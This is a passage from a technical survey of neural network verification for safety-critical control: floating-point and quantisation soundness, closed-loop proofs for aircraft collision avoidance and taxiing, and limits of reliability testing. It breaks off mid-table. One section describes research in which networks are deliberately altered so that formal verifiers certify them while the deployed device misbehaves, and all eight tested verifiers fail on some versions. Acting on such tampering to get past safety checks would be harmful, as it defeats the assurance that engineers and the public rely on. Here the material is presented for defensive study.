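Quantisation causes larger changes. A quantised network stores its numbers as small integers with a fixed scale, which saves memory and time. The program rounds each value to the nearest step and replaces values outside the integer range with the nearest limit. A more precise format isn't automatically safer when the proof leaves no margin. For example, the two-input network satisfies y ≤ 0.8 when both inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.9. If the program rounds the inputs to steps of 1/256, the largest output is 204/256, or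 0.797, and the property still holds. With steps of 1/1,024, the largest output is 820/1,024, or 0.801, and the property fails.

Cutting off large values can matter more than rounding. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) tests ACAS Xu networks with an 8-bit input format that ranges from −0.5 to 0.496. On the benchmark's scale, 0.496 corresponds to a distance of about 49,700 feet. The paper tests only inputs around one point, where the cutoff does no harm, but a program that used the format over the whole domain would treat every greater distance as 49,700 feet. Property 1 starts at 55,948 feet, so the quantised network would never receive an input from that property's input set.

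### Sound for the model, unsound for the device

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if the range it computes always contains the network's exact output. They argue that this doesn't guarantee practical soundness, which requires the range to contain every output the deployed program can produce.

The sum above shows why. Suppose a single-precision verifier evaluates it in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. No step needs rounding, so the verifier returns the range from 1 to 1, which is correct for the exact sum. If the device adds the 1 before subtracting, it outputs 0, which is outside that range. A verifier that followed the device's order and rounded its limits outwards would return the range from 0 to 2, which contains both 0 and 1.

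Interval bounds are reliable for a device that always adds numbers in the same order, as long as the verifier copies that order and the device's precision and rounding. But graphics processors often split a long sum among many parallel workers, and the order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that if a device may use any order, interval bounds miss a possible output for some sums. Linear methods such as CROWN have the same weakness, because for a plain sum they reduce to intervals. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find the extreme result, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

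Someone can exploit this gap by building a network that behaves normally in the verifier's arithmetic but differently once deployed. To test whether verifiers detect this, Szász and colleagues altered a network that recognises handwritten digits, producing several versions. They ran eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) in ten configurations, with 100 images each. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images on the altered network.

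None of the tools the researchers tested was practically sound. All ten configurations failed on two of the four kinds of altered network and all ten passed on a third. On the fourth, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed and the other six failed. The researchers attribute those four passes to luck, since none of the methods guarantees them.

Device settings affected the results as much as the theory predicts. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one altered network classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. However, one of the two kinds of altered network that defeated every verifier never malfunctioned in the eight environments the researchers tried, so for that kind they showed only that a guarantee was missing.

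Networks that nobody has tampered with look much less fragile. Murray searched three image classifiers for pairs of inputs that a certifier assuming exact arithmetic declares safe, but that are unsafe when the network runs in single precision. Such pairs exist, but only for image changes between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the standard tests allow changes of 0.141 to 0.3. At the standard sizes, the search refuted no certificate for a test image. Manino and colleagues found something similar when they converted competition networks to C, a language common in embedded devices, and re-ran the known counterexamples. All the counterexamples failed to reproduce for only 2 of the 208 violated properties.

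For a network that a team trained itself and runs in single precision, I would worry more about the input scaling and the export than about rounding. Heavy quantisation should be analysed separately. I would not assume the same priorities for a network from an outside supplier, because a proof about the exact function does not protect against deliberate tampering of this kind.

### Verifying the code itself

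The most direct approach is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues turned networks into C code, wrote each property as a condition in the code, and ran general software verifiers on the result. These verifiers can account for every rounding step. The collection, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They ran eight tools for up to 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

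| Tool | Correct | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |

The other four tools each solved fewer than 40 programs. Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste time but don't lead anyone to deploy an unsafe network. The tools' difficulty with larger networks is a bigger problem. They solved 42% of the programs that contain a single layer. Of the 331 programs from the neural network competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other tools none, although these networks have at most 512 hidden units. Most of these tools therefore probably can't verify an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 units. Progress has also been uneven, since ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, while its 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114.

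This method is worth trying on single layers and on small routines around a network, such as input scaling. It covers only the C program, not changes the compiler makes to it.

### One definition for running and proving

George and colleagues try to remove the conversions instead. Their system, TorchLean, is built on Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs with a small trusted core. An engineer defines the network once in Lean and uses that definition to train, run and verify it. Other verifiers can supply proof certificates, which Lean checks against the same definition. TorchLean also specifies single-precision arithmetic down to the individual bits.

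Checking this way is slower and proves less. On 30 properties of a digit classifier, the checks in Lean proved 6, while an outside tool reported 13 as proved, though Lean had not yet confirmed them. In another experiment, one stage of designing a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with the exact description of single-precision arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

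Part of the gap also remains because, for the 30 properties, Lean calculated with the computer's fast floating-point numbers, which its trusted core can't reason about. When TorchLean uses a graphics processor, the proof doesn't cover the routines that run on it either. George and colleagues record each such dependence as a named assumption, for example about the rounding mode or the order of additions. That record may be the most useful part for someone who has to approve a deployment, because it shows what the team still has to test.

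### Fixed-point arithmetic

A program can also avoid floating point by storing every number as a whole number of equal steps. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order unless the total grows too large for the format. Szász and colleagues mention this approach as a way to achieve practical soundness.

Rounding still occurs after multiplication. With steps of 0.01, 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, which rounds to 0. Ten such products add up to 0.049, but a program gets 0 if it rounds each product before adding and 0.05 if it rounds only the sum. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) recommends rounding only the sum for this reason.

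Since every rounding step has a known maximum error, an engineer can calculate a limit on the error in the final output. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) derives such a limit for each unit. These limits grow from layer to layer, and *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations* found them too loose for practical use on ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers.

Small networks do better, at least on small input sets. Debbas and colleagues bounded the error of ten quantised ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. When each scaled input could move by 3/256 around the test point, the error range was 1.4 wide on average, and the calculation took 94 milliseconds. When the inputs could move by 26/256, the same method gave a range 706 wide, and the best alternative gave 435. Property 1's limit of 1,500 is about 4 on the networks' output scale, so an error range of 1.4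 may be tolerable, but one of 435 is too wide to be useful.

The ranges widen so much because the method bounds the original and quantised networks separately and then subtracts one range from the other. For the two-input network on the unit square, both networks' outputs range from 0 to 1, so the subtraction allows an error anywhere between −1 and 1. With input steps of 1/256, the true error never exceeds 0.004.

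An engineer can get around this by cutting the input set into small boxes. Property 3 needs 81 boxes of the smaller size, which take about 8 seconds per network, if the error ranges there are as narrow as at the test point. The whole input domain would need about 140 million boxes and five months of computing on one machine. This suggests quantising a network only where the team needs to prove a few narrow properties.

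### Leaving a margin on the output

The remaining option is to prove a stricter bound than the system needs. If the program's output can differ from the exact output y by at most E, and must not exceed a limit c, the engineer uses an ordinary verifier to prove y ≤ c − E. For the two-input network, a verifier can prove y ≤ 0.78 for inputs between 0.11 and 0.89. This bound is 0.02 below the limit of 0.8, which is enough to cover the error from rounding inputs to steps of 1/64 or finer.

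A margin can also cover changes in the order of operations. For a sum of n numbers, a textbook result limits the rounding error in any order to about

(n − 1) × u × S,

where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, this gives a limit of 4, while the actual error is at most 1. The limit is generous, but it is safe without any knowledge of the order.

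Murray applies this idea to image classifiers. The exact-arithmetic check certifies an image if the gap between the winning score and every other score exceeds Lε, where ε is the permitted change to the image and L is the most that the gap can shrink per unit of change. The new check requires the gap to exceed Lε + E, where E is an upper bound on the effect of rounding for every permitted image. The table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the method certified.

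| Images | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and used the results to tighten E. The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. The single-precision version of GPUPoly, an established verifier that also accounts for rounding, certified at most 0.02% of the images on four of the five networks. GPUPoly adds an allowance to every product, and these allowances compound from layer to layer, while Murray's method subtracts a single allowance at the output.

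Murray also tampered with three of the networks to make their rounding errors very large. The exact-arithmetic certifier still issued certificates for these networks, and a search refuted 24, 204 and 370 of those certificates, respectively. The new check issued no certificates for the altered networks at the standard sizes.

The margin eliminated no certificates in double precision, but the method could certify nothing in half precision, which has 11 binary digits. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python. The theory also doesn't yet cover merged operations or special low-precision hardware.

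A margin seems the best default of the four replies. It works with existing verifiers and requires one more run with a stricter constraint. For networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, I would combine it with double precision. All 45 networks would then take up about 5 megabytes, and a device that needs one advisory per second has ample time for the extra computation.

### A check list for the target device

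1. Freeze everything that can affect the output: the weights, the input scaling, the rule for choosing an advisory, the ONNX operator set, the compiler and its settings, the libraries and drivers, the number format, the batch size, the number of parallel workers and the processor model. Switch on any setting that fixes the order of operations. A later change to any of these items means repeating the steps below.

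2. Compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, for the exported network, the property files and the compiled program. Store the hashes with the verdicts, and have the device compare its program with the stored hash each time it starts. A matching hash shows that the file is the same one, but not that the file is correct.

3. Run the verifier again on the exported file that the compiler received, with slightly wider input ranges and the margin E in the output constraint. If the device runs a quantised network, either verify that version or include its error bound in E.

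4. Run a common set of inputs through the training framework, the exported file and the program on the device. Include the corners of each input set, points just outside them, every known counterexample, and inputs for which the two best scores are almost equal. Start from raw sensor values, so that the comparison includes the scaling.

5. Compare the device's scores with a double-precision reference, and record the largest difference as well as every changed advisory. A difference above E means that the error bound or the program is wrong. A smaller difference is reassuring but doesn't prove the bound, since the worst input may not be in the set.

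6. Repeat the same inputs many times on the device, under full load and after a restart, and compare the outputs bit by bit. If they vary, the order of operations isn't fixed, and the margin has to cover every order the device might use.

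## Checking the network together with the system it controls

Even a proof that is correct for the exact program on the device can cover only a single run of the network. ACAS Xu runs the network about once a second, so a series of advisories can end in a collision even if each one satisfies every property the engineer specified.

The two-neuron network whose output y always equals its input x shows how this happens. Suppose it steers a vehicle along a line. The input x is the vehicle's distance to the right of the line in metres, and each second the vehicle moves 2.1 × y metres to the left. An engineer can prove that the vehicle never steers away from the line, because y always has the same sign as x. But the new position is x − 2.1x = −1.1x, so the vehicle crosses the line and ends up slightly farther away on the other side. If it starts 0.5 metres from the line, it is more than 1 metre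 away after eight seconds. If the vehicle moves 1.5 × y metres each second instead, the new position is −0.5x and the vehicle settles on the line. The network and its verification results are the same in both cases, so the engineer has to analyse the vehicle too.

### Working forwards or backwards

A closed-loop analysis needs the network, a model of the physics, a set of start states and a set of unsafe states. The forward method bounds the network's outputs over the start states, uses the physics model to compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats both steps from that set. If the sets never touch an unsafe state and eventually stop changing, the modelled system is safe for all time. If the analysis stops at ten seconds of modelled time, the proof covers only that period.

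Errors build up with each step. If the well-behaved vehicle, with the factor 1.5, starts between 0 and 0.5 metres from the line, the output is also between 0 and 0.5. Plain intervals ignore how the output depends on the position, so they put the next position between 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, while the true range is −0.25 to 0. After another second the computed range is −1.5 to 1.625 metres, although the real vehicle has moved closer to the line. Splitting the start range into five cells and treating each separately narrows the first step's range to between −0.35 and 0.1. Most forward methods therefore use many small cells, or sets that keep track of how the output depends on the position.

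The backward method starts from the unsafe states and works back one step at a time through the states that could have led to them. If it reaches a start state, it has found a path to an unsafe state, and if it runs out of earlier states first, no such path exists. Suppose every position more than 1 metre from the line is unsafe. With the factor 2.1, the vehicle must have been more than 0.91 metres away one second before, and more than 0.47 metres away eight seconds before, which includes the start at 0.5. With the factor 1.5, it must have been more than 2 metres away one second before and more than 4 metres away two seconds before, so the search moves away from the start states and never reaches them.

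### Proofs for two simplified collision-avoidance systems

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied the forward method to two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. HorizontalCAS gives turn advisories, and VerticalCAS gives climb and descent advisories. For each cell, a verifier finds every advisory the network could give within it. The method then assumes the network could give any of these advisories at any point in the cell, computes the region the aircraft could be in a second later, and marks every cell that region touches.

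Analyzing HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even though both speeds were fixed, at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. The reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation. The aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart, which counts as safe because a near mid-air collision requires a horizontal distance below 500 feet. Analyzing VerticalCAS with an intruder in level flight took 5.5 hours of processor time.

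Julian and Kochenderfer then loosened the assumptions until the proof failed.

| System | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Pilot accelerates exactly as advised | Safe |
| VerticalCAS | Acceleration off by up to 5 ft/s² | Safe, by 1 foot |
| VerticalCAS | Acceleration off by up to 6 ft/s² | No proof |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot up to 3 seconds late | No proof until a rule limits reversals |
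| HorizontalCAS | Exact turn rates, intruder flies straight | Safe |
| HorizontalCAS | Turn rates off by up to 0.2 degrees per second | Safe only after retraining |
| HorizontalCAS | Position error of up to 5% | No proof |
| HorizontalCAS | Both aircraft equally fast | No proof |

The computed sets are larger than the true ones, so "no proof" doesn't mean that a collision is possible. But some of the failures look real. If the pilot responds late, VerticalCAS may advise a descent, detect that the aircraft is still climbing, and switch to a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. The rule in the table blocks a second reversal. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute the failure at equal speeds to loose bounds, but they also warn that the method can't prove safety against an intruder as fast and agile as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase the ownship. The HCAS Safety Net described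 earlier assumes this case, with both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu benchmark is harder because both aircraft's speeds vary between encounters and the system switches among 45 larger networks. Bak and Tran set out to prove the system safe under assumptions that all favour it. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship keeps its speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A real system also faces noise, delay and intruders that turn, so a collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the system, while a proof of safety is fairly weak evidence for it.

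Bak and Tran also changed the system slightly by adding a step that rounds the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds to the centre of a grid cell before each run of the network. The weights stay the same, unlike in the quantised networks of the previous section. As in the 2026 Safety Net, rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so they can run the network on each one that matters and don't need a verifier.

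They then searched backwards from every possible collision. They placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divided the unsafe states by the ownship's position (4 squares of 500 feet), its speed (11 ranges), the intruder's speed (12), the ownship's heading (240), the previous advisory (5), and whether the aircraft were level or closing vertically (2):

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.

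For each partition, the search works as follows:

1. Undo one second of flight under the previous advisory. For a given turn rate the motion is linear, so this step adds no error.
2. Find all the rounding cells that the resulting set of earlier states touches.
3. Run the network on each cell and keep the cell only if the network gives the advisory assumed in step 1. The advisory before that is unknown, so try all five possibilities.
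4. If a remaining cell lies beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. If no cells remain, the partition is safe. Otherwise, repeat the steps from the cells that remain.

A path in the rounded system might not exist in the original, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks. If the replay produced no collision, they halved a rounding step and searched again. They prove that this procedure ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

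Finding a collision usually took less than a minute, and the first ones found also occurred in the original networks. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the system immediately advises a turn, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A longer detection range might prevent that. In a more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind and the ownship is already moving away from its path, but the system turns the ownship back into it. Without the system, these two aircraft would not have collided. In a third case, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π. These values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a range.

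Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran tried restricting its speed. For speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe with rounding steps of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof checked 3.7 million partitions in 32 minutes on a large server. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and a further search found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. Requiring a slow intruder did not rule out collisions, since one occurred with an intruder at 390.1 feet per second.

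Random simulation would have suggested a much lower minimum speed for the ownship. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, a hundred for level flight and a hundred for aircraft that were closing vertically. The level-flight batches averaged 17.07 collisions each, and the others averaged 0.07. In the level-flight collisions, the mean speed was 133.4 feet per second for the ownship and 997.8 for the intruder. (One sentence in the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft.) The fastest ownship to collide in the 150 million level encounters was flying at 452.3 feet per second. An engineer with only these results might have set a minimum speed of 500, but the backward search found level-flight collisions at ownship speeds up to 881.6.

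The proof therefore supports deployment only under narrow conditions. The deployed system has to include the rounding step, because the original networks have no proof at any speed. The ownship has to stay between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (592 to 711 knots), and a fallback has to take over whenever it flies slower, including during every take-off and landing. Under the German Aerospace Center's limit of 600 knots, the proof would cover only speeds from 592 to 600 knots. Someone also has to show that intruders fly straight, or extend the model to those that don't.

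The assumption of instant, exact turns is least realistic at these speeds. An aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second must bank about 58 degrees to make a level turn at 3 degrees per second, and it can't reach that angle instantly. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran describe how to extend the method to continuous time but did not do so for this proof.

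Despite the restricted result, the networks can be safe at some lower speeds. The same method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds at HorizontalCAS's fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. Much of the optimism about HorizontalCAS therefore comes from studying one pair of speeds. A team whose aircraft cruises at a known speed could try to prove safety at that speed, but the proof would have to cover every intruder speed the team expects to meet.

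### What closed-loop tools can prove in 2026

Researchers compare general closed-loop tools in ARCH-COMP, a yearly event that has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table gives some results for three of the tools.

| Benchmark | Period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
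| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 5 s | Holds, 3 s | Holds, 3 s | Holds, 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | Holds, 412 s | Holds, 135 s | No proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | Holds, 2 s | Holds, 22 s | Holds, 8 s |
| Quadrotor reaching its altitude | 5 s | Holds, 33 s | Holds, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | Unknown | Holds, 67 s | Holds, 825 s |
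| Simple aeroplane model | 2 s | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The controllers are much smaller than the image networks in VNN-COMP, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025. The docking benchmark is still unsolved because the tools are bad at handling its speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other spacecraft. The robot results are more encouraging. After developers trained the second controller on whole sets of states rather than single points, CORA needed 2 seconds for the proof instead of almost 7 minutes.

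The start sets matter as much as the verdicts. JuliaReach completed a proof for the quadrotor only after the team shrank each of the six start ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. The car benchmark covers only the first 5 seconds after the car ahead starts to brake, and the initial speeds vary by just 0.2. A deployment would need many such proofs, joined so that each one starts where another ends.

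Sasaki and colleagues also report two cases in which the verdict depends on how the world outside the network is modeled. In one, the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller measures the pendulum every 0.05 seconds and holds its output steady in between. Three tools prove that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles in time. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and with continuous control the pendulum arrives too late. Faster feedback breaks the property here, so an engineer has to model the timing that the device actually uses.

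In a benchmark based on VerticalCAS, the result similarly depends on what the pilot is assumed to do. The ownship is about 130 feet above the intruder and descending, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach find that the property holds if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. It fails if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The aircraft remain horizontally separated for at least another 15 seconds, so a violation isn't yet a collision.

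### A camera in the loop

The systems described so far receive positions and speeds as numbers. A camera makes closed-loop analysis harder, because the model must also describe which image the network receives in each state. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with TaxiNet, a Boeing network that guides an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. It takes an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer.

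*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced the taxiing benchmark described earlier, in which an image generator supplies the network's input. The combined network has only four inputs, so the forward method applies to it as it does to HorizontalCAS. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere across the 20-metre-wide runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, comes close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

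This guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The researchers trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They also narrowed the range of the two inputs that vary the scene from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. This is reasonable, but it excludes those images from the proof, and some real images might resemble them. To check the generator, the researchers computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce, and most distances were small. This result supports the proof only for the same stretch of runway in the same simulated conditions.

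The proof also depends on assumptions about the rest of the loop. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, a 2024 paper on the same taxiing system, notes that the earlier proof assumed the controller acts exactly once a second. The proved property may also be too weak. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, while the first of the two proved properties only requires it to stay on the runway, which allows it to be up to 10 metres from the centre line.

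*SAVER* (2024), which verifies networks by sampling, got a less favourable result for the same runway and steering rule when it added random noise to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centre line with a heading of 10 degrees. After 100 metres, which takes 20 seconds, its probability of being within 1 metre of the line was below 90%. The earlier proof still holds, because the generator adds no such noise, but a team has to find out how noisy its camera is before relying on that proof.

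*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and network with measured error rates, so it needs no model of the images. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it mistook one situation for another. When the aircraft was pointing right of the taxiway, the network classified it correctly in 51.6% of the images, as pointing straight in 37.7%, and as pointing left in 10.7%. They combined these error rates with a coarse model of the aircraft and controller, then used a standard tool to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second, however large the network is.

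The method produces a probability, which suits a camera system better than a yes or no. It assumes that the images are a fair sample of those in service and that conditions stay the same. It also treats the error at each step as independent of the others, which won't be true of a real camera system. If errors were independent, the probability of three wrong readings in a row for an aircraft pointing to the right would be 0.484³, or 11%. If low sun causes the error and stays in view for all three readings, the probability could be close to 48%. Runs of similar errors push aircraft off taxiways, so the computed risk is probably too low. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the computed risk falls if the system rejects images for which the network's internal values suggest a large error, but that check relies on the same images.

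### Can anyone model an open environment well enough?

Each of these proofs assumes a model of the world, such as an intruder that flies straight or a generator of runway images. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building safety guarantees for advanced AI in the same way, using three parts: a *world model* of how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification* of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification under the world model. The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs or a limit on the probability of failure.

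One objection is that nobody can model an open environment well enough. An engineer can allow for a known uncertainty, such as a pilot who turns too slowly, by widening a range in the model. But if the model omits an effect entirely, there is no range to widen, and the proof doesn't reveal the omission. Widening the ranges can also make the proof fail. HorizontalCAS was safe with exact turn rates, but the proof failed when the researchers loosened them slightly. If the ranges are narrow enough for a proof, the model may be false, and making it true may require ranges so wide that no controller passes. The problem should get worse when the environment includes people, since they react to what the system does and physics doesn't limit their choices as tightly as it limits an aircraft's turn.

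Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this in their definition, which requires the world model only to include the effects that matter for the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. A collision proof, for example, needs a limit on how fast an intruder can turn, but not a model of why it turns. This approach sometimes works. The VerticalCAS proof held despite errors of up to 5 feet per second squared in the pilot's acceleration. The definition also allows a distribution over several world models, so a team that is unsure which one is right can give each a weight. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the weights are, and it doesn't account for possibilities that nobody thought of.

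Testing also depends on a model. A team that relies on a million test drives assumes that later drives will resemble them, and it may never write that assumption down. A closed-loop proof makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can dispute them and sensors can check some of them during operation. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them true. Bak and Tran's most convincing results are the collisions they found, because anyone can replay a collision, whereas the safety proof needs every assumption to hold.

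*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". It adds that guarantees can be limited to some modules of a system. The robot controller with a small verified network, described earlier, is an example. Verifying only some modules seems the most promising approach for now, but it doesn't cover harm that those modules can't prevent.

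In later work, researchers try to learn the world model from data and measure its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a simpler, symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. The paper sets out a research agenda and cites earlier results in which researchers learned such models and could measure their error.

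A measured error is useful only if it stays small over time. Suppose the model's prediction for the next second is wrong by at most e, and the system multiplies any existing error by at most L each second. After T seconds, the total error is at most

e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

For the vehicle that settles on its line, L = 0.5, so an error of 1 centimetre each second never adds up to more than 2 centimetres. For the vehicle that drifts away, L = 1.1, and the same error can add up to as much as 11.6 metres after 50 seconds. The two models predict the next second equally well, but only the first could be used to prove that the vehicle stays on a narrow path. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can spread into later decisions and persist when the model learns from them.

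The value of e is also hard to establish in an open environment. A team can measure it only in situations it has data for, but the proof is valid only if e holds in every situation the system can reach. For an aircraft on a known runway, the team can collect data across most of the relevant positions, speeds and weather conditions. But if a system encounters new people and places every day, its largest errors are likely to be in situations nobody has measured.

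## Estimating the failure rate in real use

Where no proof applies, a team can run the system, count its failures, and calculate how high the failure rate could still be. That rate depends on the *operating distribution*, which describes how often each input occurs in real use, and it can be far from the violation rate by volume. For the two-input network y = |x₁ − x₂|, the property y ≤ 0.8 fails on 4% of the unit square. If both inputs follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the property fails on about 1.5 inputs in 100 million. If x₁ clusters around 0.9 and x₂ around 0.1, it fails about half the time.

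### The rule of three

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability p, regardless of the other trials. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. For example, the bound is 0.3% after 1,000 failure-free trials and 0.01% after 30,000.

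Each failure in n trials raises the bound, to about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two, and 7.8/n with three. If the team repairs the network after a failure, it has to start counting trials again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different network.

### Targets that testing can't reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reports that engineers have traditionally required life-critical systems to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. For a target of one failure in 10⁹ hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours. One system would need about 342,000 years to accumulate them, and a hundred systems running at once would need about 3,420 years.

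Butler and Finelli work through an example that is ten times stricter, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Running trials faster than real time helps only to a limited extent. ACAS Xu would give about 10¹³ advisories in 3 billion hours. At 20 microseconds each, the best time for the German Aerospace Center's Safety Nets, a thousand processors could compute them in two and a half days. But someone has to check whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing it. Successive advisories depend on each other, so each trial should be a whole encounter. A simulator can generate any number of encounters, but they only give a meaningful estimate of the failure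 rate if each kind occurs as often in the simulator as it does in the air.

Software engineers have tried to shorten the wait by extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the ten-hour target, and finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

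A team could also run three separately developed versions and take a majority vote. If each fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input per second, the system then fails about once in 10⁸ hours. Without independence, the failure probability could be as high as 1% per hour. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would allow. Neural networks trained on the same data may well share mistakes too. Voting may improve a system, but a team can't multiply the failure rates without evidence about joint failures. Collecting that evidence takes as long as testing the whole system.

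Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Cars have a less demanding target because human drivers crash fairly often. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the formula behind the rule of three to calculate that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table also gives the distances for two harder goals that allow for failures.

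| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
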